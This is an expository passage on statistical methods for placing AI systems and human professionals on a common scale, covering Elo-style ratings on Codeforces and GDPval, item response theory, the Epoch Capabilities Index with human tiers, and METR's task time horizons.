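The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. If people play only people and AI systems play only AI systems, the results fit equally well whether the AI systems are rated 500 points above the people or 500 below. A chain of games must therefore connect the two groups. An AI system that has never played a person can still get a rating on the human scale by playing a system that has. But if the only link is a set of 100 games that estimates the rating difference with a standard error of 35 points, every AI system's rating relative to people is at least that uncertain, however many games the systems play against one another.

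In chess, the most famous match linking the human and computer rating scales had only six games. IBM's Deep Blue won it in 1997 against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with two wins, three draws and one loss. That score puts the machine 58 points above him, with a 95% interval of very roughly −138 to 255, so the match could not show which was the stronger player. On lists based on games between programs, the best programs are now rated above 3600, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Even if the link between the two scales were wrong by several hundred points, the best programs would still be ahead.

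### Programming ratings without a live contest

Competitive programmers solve algorithmic problems against the clock, and the website Codeforces gives them Elo-style ratings. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, calculated such ratings for language models that had not taken part in the contests. After each contest, Codeforces gives every problem a difficulty rating $d$, the rating at which a contestant has a 50% chance of solving it. The researchers treated each problem as an opponent with that rating and looked for the model rating $r$ that maximises

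$$\sum_i \left[y_i \ln \pi_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-\pi_i)\right] - \frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the model solved problem $i$ and 0 if it did not, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of success by the Elo formula. The last term pulls the estimate towards a typical rating $\mu$. Without it, a model that solved nothing would have a rating of minus infinity.

A rating corrects for the difficulty of the problems, which a plain pass rate does not. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that call for two pointers, a simple technique, and 37% of those that need a segment tree, a data structure. The segment-tree problems were much harder, with an average difficulty of 2629 against 1777, so the model's rating was higher on them, at 2495 against 1923. CodeElo, an earlier benchmark that also rated models against Codeforces contestants, compared topics by pass rate, which Zheng and colleagues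 consider misleading.

The rating depends heavily on the rules:

| Model and conditions | Codeforces-scale rating |
|---|---|
| o4-mini-medium, one attempt, no tools | 1793 |
| o4-mini-medium, ten attempts, no tools | 2334 |
| o4-mini-high, one attempt, no tools | 2116 |
| o4-mini, several attempts, with a terminal (OpenAI's figure) | 2719 |

A player rated 2116 should score 3% against one rated 2719. Zheng and colleagues suspect that tools explain most of the gap of about 400 points that remains after ten attempts. With a terminal, a model can compile its code, run the sample inputs and check its answers against those of a slow but reliable program. The two ratings may also come from different reasoning settings, so how much of the gap is due to tools is uncertain.

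A rating of 2116 is probably too low for a comparison with people. Contestants can test their code before they submit it, and a problem counts as solved if any of their submissions passes. Among 125 failed submissions by o3-mini and 125 by people with similar ratings, the model had 45 more that failed even on the sample inputs, which a person would normally have run first. But contestants receive a penalty for each wrong submission, so 2719, which allows ten attempts without penalty, may be too high.

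Speed matters too, because contestants who solve a problem sooner rank higher. Zheng and colleagues say that assuming infinite typing speed adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating. Their own method counts only whether the model solved the problem. Time pressure still affects the result, because the difficulty ratings come from timed contests. Some problems have high ratings partly because few contestants got to them in time.

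Newer models have much higher ratings. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists 2176 for GPT-5 and 2887 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the top 0.1% of Codeforces participants have ratings above 2700, so Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated higher than nearly all of them.

### Professionals' work against AI work

Patwardhan and colleagues used head-to-head comparison for office work, which had no existing contests. Their benchmark, GDPval, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The comparisons cover 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. Graders from the same occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work by a professional and by AI models. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

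Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Each model made three attempts at each task and three graders judged each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. The 95% margin of error lies between ±2.2 points, which assumes that all the comparisons are independent, and ±6.6 points, which assumes that the nine verdicts on a task are always identical.

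### How ties move the crossover

Ties can be common enough to determine who seems to be ahead. In the invented contract test, the system alone was right on 48 of the 400 contracts, the lawyer alone was right on 40, and the other 312 were ties.

| A tie counts as | The system's score | The lawyers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 10% |
| Half a win | 51% | 49% |
| A full win | 90% | 88% |

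Seen alone, the 12% would make the system look far behind, and the 90% would make it look like an easy winner. A score of 50% means equality only in the middle row, because that is the only row that adds up to 100%.

Patwardhan and colleagues count ties as full wins and compare the result with 50%. Epoch AI, which republishes GDPval scores, shows the rate of outright wins by default. Suppose that 20% of comparisons are ties. A model then reaches 50% wins-or-ties when it wins 30% and loses 50%. Its expected score is 40%, which puts it 70 rating points behind the professionals. It reaches 50% outright wins when it is 70 points ahead. If its win rate rises by two percentage points a month, it reaches the first threshold ten months before the second. A second professional of equal skill would win or tie 60% of the time, so 60% would be the fair threshold for a model's wins-or-ties rate.

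The latest scores are high enough that this choice hardly matters. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on Patwardhan and colleagues' benchmark in December 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported wins-or-ties rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Graders preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's in the other 15.1% of comparisons, so GPT-5.5 won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more of all comparisons were ties.

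That puts GPT-5.5 ahead of the professionals on tasks like these, which come with full instructions and the necessary files. GDPval leaves out work that involves talking to other people or using a company's own software, and Patwardhan and colleagues found models did worse when the request gave less context.

### What the judges reward

The human graders in GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time. If there were no ties and all graders made independent errors at the same rate, each would pick the better piece of work in about 82% of comparisons. A model that was better on every task would then win only about 82% of comparisons, a lead of about 270 rating points. Random errors of this kind move measured win rates towards 50%, except when the true rate is already 50%, which they leave unchanged.

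A style preference that graders share is worse, because it can change whether a model counts as matching human performance. Removing the labels doesn't fully hide who did the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders who recognise AI work may mark it up or down for that reason alone.

Layout also affects the verdicts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 45% of comparisons on spreadsheets and 48% on presentations. GPT-5 won 36% on spreadsheets, and both models did worse on plain text. The article suggests that neat formatting earns points even when the content is no better. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. When they told GPT-5 to check its work, including how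 the pages looked, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

Whether this is a bias depends on the claim. A client who orders a presentation is paying for its appearance too. In a contract review, a clear layout is pleasant, but it doesn't make up for a missed clause. Evaluators who want to separate style from substance can add a term to the model:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{R_A-R_B}{174} + \beta z$$

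Here $z$ is the difference in length, or in some measure of formatting, and $\beta$ is how strongly judges respond to it. The ratings then estimate who would win if both pieces had the same length. This works only if length varies on both sides. If every AI review is 2,000 words long and every lawyer's is 500, we can't tell from the data whether judges prefer the AI's reviews or just longer ones.

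### When one number is not enough

Giving each player a single rating assumes that the player who is stronger on one kind of problem is stronger on the others too. This assumption holds better for people than for AI systems. o4-mini-high had an overall rating of 2116, which put it in the top 1.5% of contestants. Zheng and colleagues rated it above 2400, the start of grandmaster level, on combinatorics, but only about 1500 on interactive problems, where a program has to exchange messages with the judging software. People's ratings varied less between topics. A person and a model both rated 2116 are therefore equal only on a particular mix of problems. The model's rating, for example, was 2235 in educational contests, which favour textbook methods, and 1840 in the mixed contests open to everybody.

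The model also assumes that results are transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. This assumption failed in Go when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any person. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, yet human amateurs could easily beat the new program. From its results against KataGo alone, the Elo formula would rate it about 600 points above KataGo and even further above the amateurs who beat it. When a rating comes from a chain of contests, one such opponent in the chain can make it badly wrong. GDPval avoids this problem because it compares each model's work directly with a professional's.

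A rating keeps the same meaning only if the pool of players and problems stays the same. Over successive contests, o4-mini-high fell from a peak above 2300 to about 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to about 1400, although neither model had changed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that contest organisers had started setting problems that AI handles badly, to stop contestants from cheating with it. Cheating could also lower a model's rating, because if many contestants secretly use AI, the problems AI can solve look easy and a model earns less credit for solving them.

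### Leaderboards without people

GDPval scores against professionals have become harder to find. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra contained none, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, instead gives Elo ratings from a leaderboard called GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis built the leaderboard on GDPval's 220 public tasks. In the leaderboard's first version, an AI judge compared the work of two AI models at a time, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

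The July ratings are 1760 for Claude Fable 5, 1748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1494 for GPT-5.5, so Sol should score about 81% against GPT-5.5. OpenAI's table has no rating for the professionals. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes version 2 as anchoring the scale to professional work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* instead anchors version 2.1 to the AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fixed at 1600. Anchoring to an AI model keeps the ratings stable but doesn't show where people would fall on the scale.

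Combining the July ratings with the earlier scores against professionals gives inconsistent estimates of human level. If we ignore ties, GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% puts it 300 points above the professionals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 67.3% puts it 125 points above them. GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1494 on the July leaderboard and Gemini has 962, so the professionals' rating would be 1194 based on GPT-5.5's results and 837 based on Gemini's. The two tests use different judges and different software around the models, and they produce different gaps between the models. To find human level on such a leaderboard, evaluators need to enter professionals' work as another competitor, have the same judges compare it with the models' work, and publish its rating.

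## Placing people and AI systems on one ability scale

Item response theory (IRT) puts test-takers and test items on one scale, where the distance between them gives the chance of a right answer. Codeforces does much the same when it rates programming problems as if they were players. With IRT, an evaluator can compare a lawyer with an AI system even if they answered different questions, as long as the evaluator knows how hard each item is. Estimates of that difficulty can depend heavily on whether they come from people's responses or AI systems' responses.

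### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. It uses the logistic curve with $x = \theta - b$, where $\theta$ is a test-taker's ability and $b$ is an item's difficulty, so $\theta - b$ is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. If one lawyer's ability is 0.5 higher than another's, her log-odds are 0.5 higher on every item, so an evaluator can compare them using any of the items. A lawyer's estimated ability depends on how many of the items she gets right, not on which ones. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes a school of researchers who treat the Rasch model as a standard that tests should meet, whereas others adapt the model to the test.

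The usual adaptation is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The new parameter $a$ is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With a discrimination of 1.2, someone whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 77% of the time, and someone one unit below succeeds 23% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.4, the figures are 60% and 40%. Multiple-choice items also need a guessing floor $c$, which is about 25% with four options and changes the formula to $c + (1-c)p$.

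Under the 2PL model, a correct answer counts for more on an item with higher discrimination. *Position* (2025) points out that two AI models with equal accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates. In a hypothetical test of 40 items, all have a difficulty of zero, half have a discrimination of 1.8, and half have a discrimination of 0.6. One system gets 14 of the high-discrimination items and 10 of the low-discrimination items right, and another gets 10 and 14. Both score 24 out of 40, but the first has an estimated ability of 0.42 and the second 0.13.

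Like the Elo scale, this one has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either, since doubling every ability and difficulty and halving the discriminations changes no prediction. For a comparison with lawyers, the natural choice is to give lawyers' abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 0.3 then means 0.3 standard deviations above the average lawyer. (Discriminations also depend on convention. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, multiply $a$ by 1.702 in their formula, so an item with a discrimination of 1.2 here would have 0.71 there.)

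### How precisely forty items place a system

An item reveals most about a test-taker who has an even chance of getting it right. Test information adds up what all the items contribute at a given ability, and the standard error follows from it:

$$I(\theta) = \sum_j a_j^2\, p_j(1-p_j) \qquad SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{I(\theta)}}$$

Suppose the contract company gives its system forty items with a discrimination of 1.2 and difficulties close to the system's ability. (All the company's numbers are invented.) Each item contributes about 1.44 × 0.25 = 0.36 units of information, for a total of 14.4 and a standard error of 0.26. If the system's estimated ability is 0.3 and lawyers' abilities follow a bell curve, the system is at the 62nd percentile of lawyers. The 95% interval for its ability runs from −0.22 to 0.82, or from about the 41st percentile to the 79th.

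That is a little more precise than the result from all 400 contracts, which put the system between the 38th and 83rd percentiles. Those contracts separated lawyers poorly. A standard deviation of 6 points around an average of 80% corresponds to a discrimination of only about 0.4, at which each item contributes 0.02 units of information instead of 0.36. But the forty items were chosen because they separate lawyers well, so they are not a random sample of contracts. They can show where the system ranks among lawyers, but not what share of customers' contracts it will get right.

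Matching the items' difficulty to the system's ability matters as much as how sharply the items distinguish ability levels. If all forty items were two units below the system's ability, it would get 92% of them right, the standard error would be 0.48, and the interval would run from the 26th percentile to the 89th. On well-matched items, a guessing floor of 25% would raise the standard error from 0.26 to 0.34, because some correct answers would be lucky guesses.

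### Calibrating the items on people

All these figures are calculated as if the item parameters were known. Estimating those parameters is called calibration, and the most direct way to get a human scale is to calibrate the items on people and then score the AI system. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) did this in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, for a task in which the test-taker decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

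Lalor and colleagues took 180 sentence pairs from an existing benchmark. All five of the benchmark's annotators had agreed on the label for half of the pairs, and only four had agreed for the other half. About 1,000 American crowd workers labelled each set of 90, and 976 and 983 remained after attention checks. The three kinds of label needed separate scales. The researchers dropped items that fitted the model badly or hardly separated strong workers from weak ones, which left 124. No scale fitted the harder "follows from" items, so they dropped them all.

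They then scored an early neural network on the five remaining scales:

| Kind of item | Network's accuracy | Ability | Percentile of crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from, easier set | 96.5% | −0.13 | 45th |
| Neither, easier set | 88.0% | 0.42 | 66th |
| Contradicts, easier set | 87.9% | 1.54 | 94th |
| Neither, harder set | 83.0% | 0.44 | 67th |
| Contradicts, harder set | 78.9% | 1.78 | 96th |

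The accuracy figures come from a larger group of items of each kind. The network had its highest accuracy but its lowest percentile on the "follows from" items, because they are easy and nearly everybody gets them right. On the "neither" items, its accuracy fell by five points from one set to the other, but its ability was almost the same on both, as it should be on a common scale.

The 45th percentile estimate is very uncertain because there were at most 30 "follows from" items, and their difficulties, from −3.3 to −1.9, were far below the network's ability. Thirty items with a difficulty of −2.5 and a discrimination of 1.5, which are typical values for that scale, would give a standard error of about 0.7, so the network could be anywhere from roughly the 6th percentile to the 91st.

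In this design the scale depends only on people's responses, so adding or removing AI systems can't change it, and one AI system is enough for a comparison. The design is expensive when the people are professionals. A study that can afford half an hour from each of 2,000 crowd workers usually can't afford the same from 2,000 lawyers. The design also assumes that an item's difficulty for people applies to AI systems. This assumption fails when an item is harder for one group than for the other at the same overall ability (differential item functioning).

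### Fitting people and AI systems together

A second design estimates all abilities and difficulties at once from the answers of people and AI systems. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare 155 players of the trivia game Quizbowl with about 70 AI systems. A Quizbowl question gives several clues, starting with the hardest. The study turned each question into several items, one with the first clue, one with the first two and so on, for a total of 3,042 items.

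They also allowed for several abilities. In a multidimensional IRT model, each test-taker has a set of abilities and each item draws on them in different proportions. In Gor and colleagues' version, the logistic curve has

$$x = \sum_k r_k(\theta_k - b_k)$$

where $r_k$ is the weight of ability $k$ for the item, and an item's weights add up to 1. Take a system with an ability of 2 in science and −1 in literature, and an item with a difficulty of zero in both. If the item draws 80% on science, $x$ is 1.4 and the chance of success is 80%. If it draws 80% on literature, $x$ is −0.4 and the chance is 40%. A second program estimated each item's weights and difficulties from its text, so the model could also make predictions for questions that nobody had answered.

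Five abilities were enough, since adding more barely improved predictions. People did better than GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, on questions that describe something indirectly without giving names. The larger language models often beat people on questions about historical events. A single ability score would have hidden these differences. The ranking is now out of date. The questions had also been public since 2011, so the models may have answered some of them correctly from memory.

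Another problem with the comparison is that most of its human ability estimates describe groups rather than individual people. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues pooled them into 20 "human agents": five individuals, five groups of 5 players, five of 10 and five of 15. Where several members of a group had tried the same question, the group's answer was decided by majority vote. Some groups never had to vote on a question because only one member had answered it.

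The researchers also filled in answers. When a player was right after the third clue, the researchers counted the later items as right too, and when a player was wrong, they counted the earlier items as wrong. This is reasonable, but it violates IRT's assumption that a test-taker's answers are independent given their ability and the items. Some of the AI systems also faced an easier test, because programs that only retrieve documents earned a point if the answer appeared anywhere in the text they found.

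### Linking two tests through shared items

When people and AI systems take different tests, the two scales have to be linked before the scores can be compared. Psychometricians usually link them by putting some of the same items in both tests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, list this kind of linking among the main uses of IRT.

Suppose that one evaluator has calibrated a contract test on lawyers, another has calibrated a newer test on AI systems, and the two share ten items. Each scale has its own zero and unit. On the lawyers' scale, the shared items' difficulties have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. On the AI scale, they have a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The same items should have the same difficulties, so the conversion has to stretch the AI scale by 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 and then shift it:

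$$\theta_{lawyers} = 1.25\,\theta_{AI} + 0.875$$

The shift is 0.5 − 1.25 × (−0.3). A system with an ability of −0.46 on the AI scale has an ability of 0.3 on the lawyers' scale.

After the conversion, the two difficulties of each shared item will still differ. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, ten shared items give the shift a standard error of 0.5/√10, or 0.16. Combining this linking error with the standard error of 0.26 from the system's own forty items widens the system's interval from the 41st–79th percentiles to the 38th–82nd. As with ratings, testing more AI systems doesn't reduce the linking error.

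Bias in the shared items is more harmful. If these items had leaked into the training data of all the AI systems, their difficulties on the AI scale might be 0.5 lower. The conversion would then add 0.625 to every system's ability, and a system at the 62nd percentile of lawyers would appear to be at the 82nd. The ranking of the AI systems would not change, so it would not reveal the error.

### Whole benchmarks as items

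The third design treats an entire benchmark as one item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and fitted

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is its slope. This is the 2PL curve with a percentage in place of a right or wrong answer. Here the links are shared test-takers instead of shared items. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is harder, and a chain of such overlaps connects benchmarks for models of 2020 with benchmarks that defeat the models of 2025.

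Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 41 benchmarks. Its *Methodology* sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models have no uncertainty on the index, and other models' intervals describe their positions relative to them. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be placed on the index. The benchmarks' slopes vary a lot. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

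Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps these difficulties and slopes fixed and recalculates the models' capabilities from one kind of benchmark, such as mathematics. An evaluator could place a group of people on the index in the same way, by treating the group's scores as if they came from another model.

A single number describes AI models fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explain an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Some of the errors are systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. When every model scores near zero, the data come from the flat part of the curve and can't show how much more ability a model would need to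 succeed.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* stresses that capability numbers have no meaning by themselves, and the numbers can shift when Epoch adds data on other models. Human scores are therefore an attractive reference point.

### Human tiers on the index

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added people to Ho and colleagues' data. The Lab collected published human scores, sorted them into groups and entered each group as if it were an AI model. On 30 mostly technical and scientific benchmarks, the groups came out in the expected order:

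| Group | Estimated capability | AI models nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | passed in late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | just below Claude 3 Opus; passed in early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro; passed in 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | just above GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

The 95% interval for the forecast runs from May 2027 to March 2028. It allows for uncertainty in the trend, but the human tiers are much less certain than this narrow interval suggests. The top-performer tier rests on two scores of 90%, one by the best player on GeoBench and one by a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on a set of competition problems. The committee tier has two data points, one of which is a rate of agreement between experts rather than a test score. The domain-expert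 tier includes the 81% score on GPQA Diamond, which the choice of questions probably inflated.

The trend is also open to dispute. Ho and colleagues' own extrapolation reaches only about 4.4 by October 2028, a year after the date the Lab gives for reaching 4.53. The two fits use slightly different data and scales (GPT-5 is at 2.65 in Ho and colleagues' fit), but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

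To get the expected order, the Lab had to leave out eight of the 38 benchmarks, the ones that are easy for people and were hard for AI. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. This happened because the index treats a benchmark as hard if AI models do badly on it, so people who do well on it seem highly capable. For example, crowd workers averaged 77% on ARC-AGI. With Epoch's current difficulty and slope for that benchmark, 77% corresponds to a capability of 151, one point above GPT-5. The experts in the data had mostly taken difficult science tests, where AI models do comparatively well, so their capability estimates got no similar boost.

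Missing data made this worse, because nobody had given average people the hardest science tests or experts the puzzles. When the Lab filled in some of the missing scores with guesses, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, but average people still ranked too high.

Removing the eight benchmarks restores a sensible order among people because it limits the claim to technical and scientific tests. One reader objected that AI can't have passed average humans, generalists and experts when all of them are still employable. The Policy Lab replied that its tiers describe accuracy on closed-ended benchmark tasks and that a model at the expert tier may not be able to replace an expert.

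### Four abilities instead of one

In late August 2026, the Lab published a second study that kept the puzzles and estimated four abilities for each test-taker. It used nine human tiers, including two for high-school students. Its Bayesian method produced a range of plausible values for every ability. Each benchmark had a difficulty, a guessing floor and a separate weight for each ability. The method added the weighted abilities, so strength in one could make up for weakness in another. A version in which a benchmark required all its abilities at once did not produce a stable result.

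Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score, about six scores per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of abilities. The Lab therefore added two assumptions, called priors. One requires domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and a committee to be at least as good as its members. The other makes it more likely, but not certain, that each new release in a family of AI models improves on the last.

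With both assumptions, all runs produced the same four abilities, which the Lab named after the benchmarks that depend on them most. The new model also predicted left-out scores much better than the single scale did. Adding only the assumption about people did not improve predictions, so that assumption doesn't explain the improvement. The data give it little support, but it has a large effect on where people are placed on the ability scales.

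In six of the ten runs, the results were as follows:

| Ability | Best models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | above every human tier (probability 85–95%) | already passed |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | reaching skilled generalists | past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | above average humans, near skilled generalists | domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
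| Older question-answering tests | below people, but with no recent models tested | none |

The other four runs fitted the scores equally well but put the human tiers much lower on agentic capabilities and somewhat higher on fluid intelligence. In that version, AI will soon pass every human tier on long tasks, while the best models still rank below the average human on puzzles. The forecast dates differ by months or years between the two solutions, and the 95% intervals extend several years further. Under Epoch AI's convergence rules for its own index, separate runs must agree almost exactly, so a fit with two solutions would fail.

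The forecasts for experts on puzzles use very little human data, because none of the study's domain-expert scores comes from ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three benchmarks that define fluid intelligence. The study instead places experts using indirect evidence from other tests and the assumption that they are at least as good as generalists. It also lists no human score for any of the three benchmarks that define agentic capabilities. The fit predates GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where the average person in the Lab's data scored 60%, so AI models probably now rank higher on fluid intelligence than the table shows.

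The result for science has better support. The best AI score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry knowledge was 81%, compared with 43% for people with PhDs in the field. But in this fit, every model since 2023 ranks above the human tiers on science, while the first study found that AI passed domain experts only in 2025. Adding newer models can't explain why the crossing date moved earlier, so the change must come from the new method and the revised data. The Lab says the early crossing reflects the tests, which measure breadth of recall more than the ability to do research.

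### When AI systems set the difficulties

Both of the Lab's studies, like most IRT work on AI, estimate item difficulties mainly from AI models' answers. Precise estimates require enough models, even when the evaluator is comparing only AI models. The standard error of an item's difficulty follows the same formula as that of an ability, with test-takers in place of items. For an item with a discrimination of 1.2 that half the test-takers get right, the standard error is about 0.05 with Lalor and colleagues' 980 people, 0.20 with 70 AI systems and 0.48 with 12. Takayama and Shimizu point out that running one model many times reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add test-takers. They describe a medical ethics study by Ebara and colleagues that treated repeated runs of four language models as simulated respondents, alongside only three physicians.

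Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much this matters. Exams typically have a modest number of items and thousands of test-takers, whose abilities roughly follow a bell curve. AI benchmarks have few models and far more items. One collection that Truong and Koyejo use, for example, has 172 models and 217,268 questions. The models' abilities may also be skewed or fall into clusters.

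Jiang and colleagues tested how well four estimation methods recovered known true values from simulated benchmark answers. They generated the answers under three common IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, and ran the test under 18,000 sets of conditions. Classical methods could become too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Jiang and colleagues advise trusting an IRT result only when the sample of AI models is large enough for the method and diagnostic checks support the fit.

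Other papers report very stable item difficulties. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) calibrated items on 12 models, then recalibrated them with each model left out in turn, and found that the difficulties barely changed. This shows that no single unusual model produced the result, but it is weaker evidence that 12 other models would give similar difficulties, because any two of the reduced samples share ten of their 11 models.

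*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models to calibrate the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Question difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models had a correlation of 0.992. But the 1,000 models include only 869 distinct ones, from 50 combinations of model family and size. If each combination had 20 models and half of the variation in their answers was shared, the design effect would be 10.5, and the 1,000 models would provide about as much evidence as 95 unrelated ones.

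The audit treats this redundancy as harmless for item difficulties, which is fair if they are used only to describe models like those in the sample. But a random split puts the same model families in both halves, so we can't infer from the high correlation that the difficulties would hold for a new kind of model, let alone for people. A question may be easy for models trained on similar text because its answer is common online, even if most lawyers would have to look it up.

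More information from each model can help when samples are small. Where it is available, Takayama and Shimizu use the probability that a model assigns to the right answer instead of marking its answer right or wrong. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding the same number with right-or-wrong answers. However, when they combined MMLU records from two leaderboards, estimated ability shifted systematically between the two testing procedures. Lawyers give only answers, not probabilities, so evaluators still have to test enough of them on the same items as the AI systems to put them on such a scale.

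## Comparing success on tasks of different length

Item response theory estimates an item's difficulty from test-takers' answers. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. METR then reports an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the system succeeds with a given probability. Hours are more familiar than points on an ability scale, but they are easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the system can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

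### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. The set released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They have not seen the project before, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knew the code would probably be faster.

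If several people finish a task, METR sets its length to the geometric mean of their times, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ times. Suppose one person finishes in one hour, another takes four, and a third gives up. The length is then $\sqrt{1 \times 4}$, or two hours, and the failed attempt doesn't affect it. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

METR then runs each AI model on each task, typically six to eight times, marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a logistic curve:

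$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, and the fit finds $h$ and the slope $\beta$ for each AI model. This is close to the 2PL model, with $\log h$ as the ability and $\log t$ as the difficulty. But the difficulties come from people's working times, and the slope belongs to the test-taker instead of the item. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. For any other success rate $p$, the horizon is

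$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

which makes the 80% horizon $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. A system with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours and a slope of 0.8 has an 80% horizon of only 24 minutes. The two horizons are not independent measurements, because one curve with two parameters produces both. METR (2026) points out that a model can even lower its 80% horizon by getting better at the hard tasks it solves 20% of the time, since this flattens the fitted curve.

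The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, with one to 20 tasks in each. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. For the confidence interval, METR uses a bootstrap that draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each sample. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12 hours.

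### The latest horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months across models going back to 2019. Using the January 2026 tasks, METR found a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days) for models since 2023.

By then, the set had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the set has few very long tasks and the lengths of many of those are guesses. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set.

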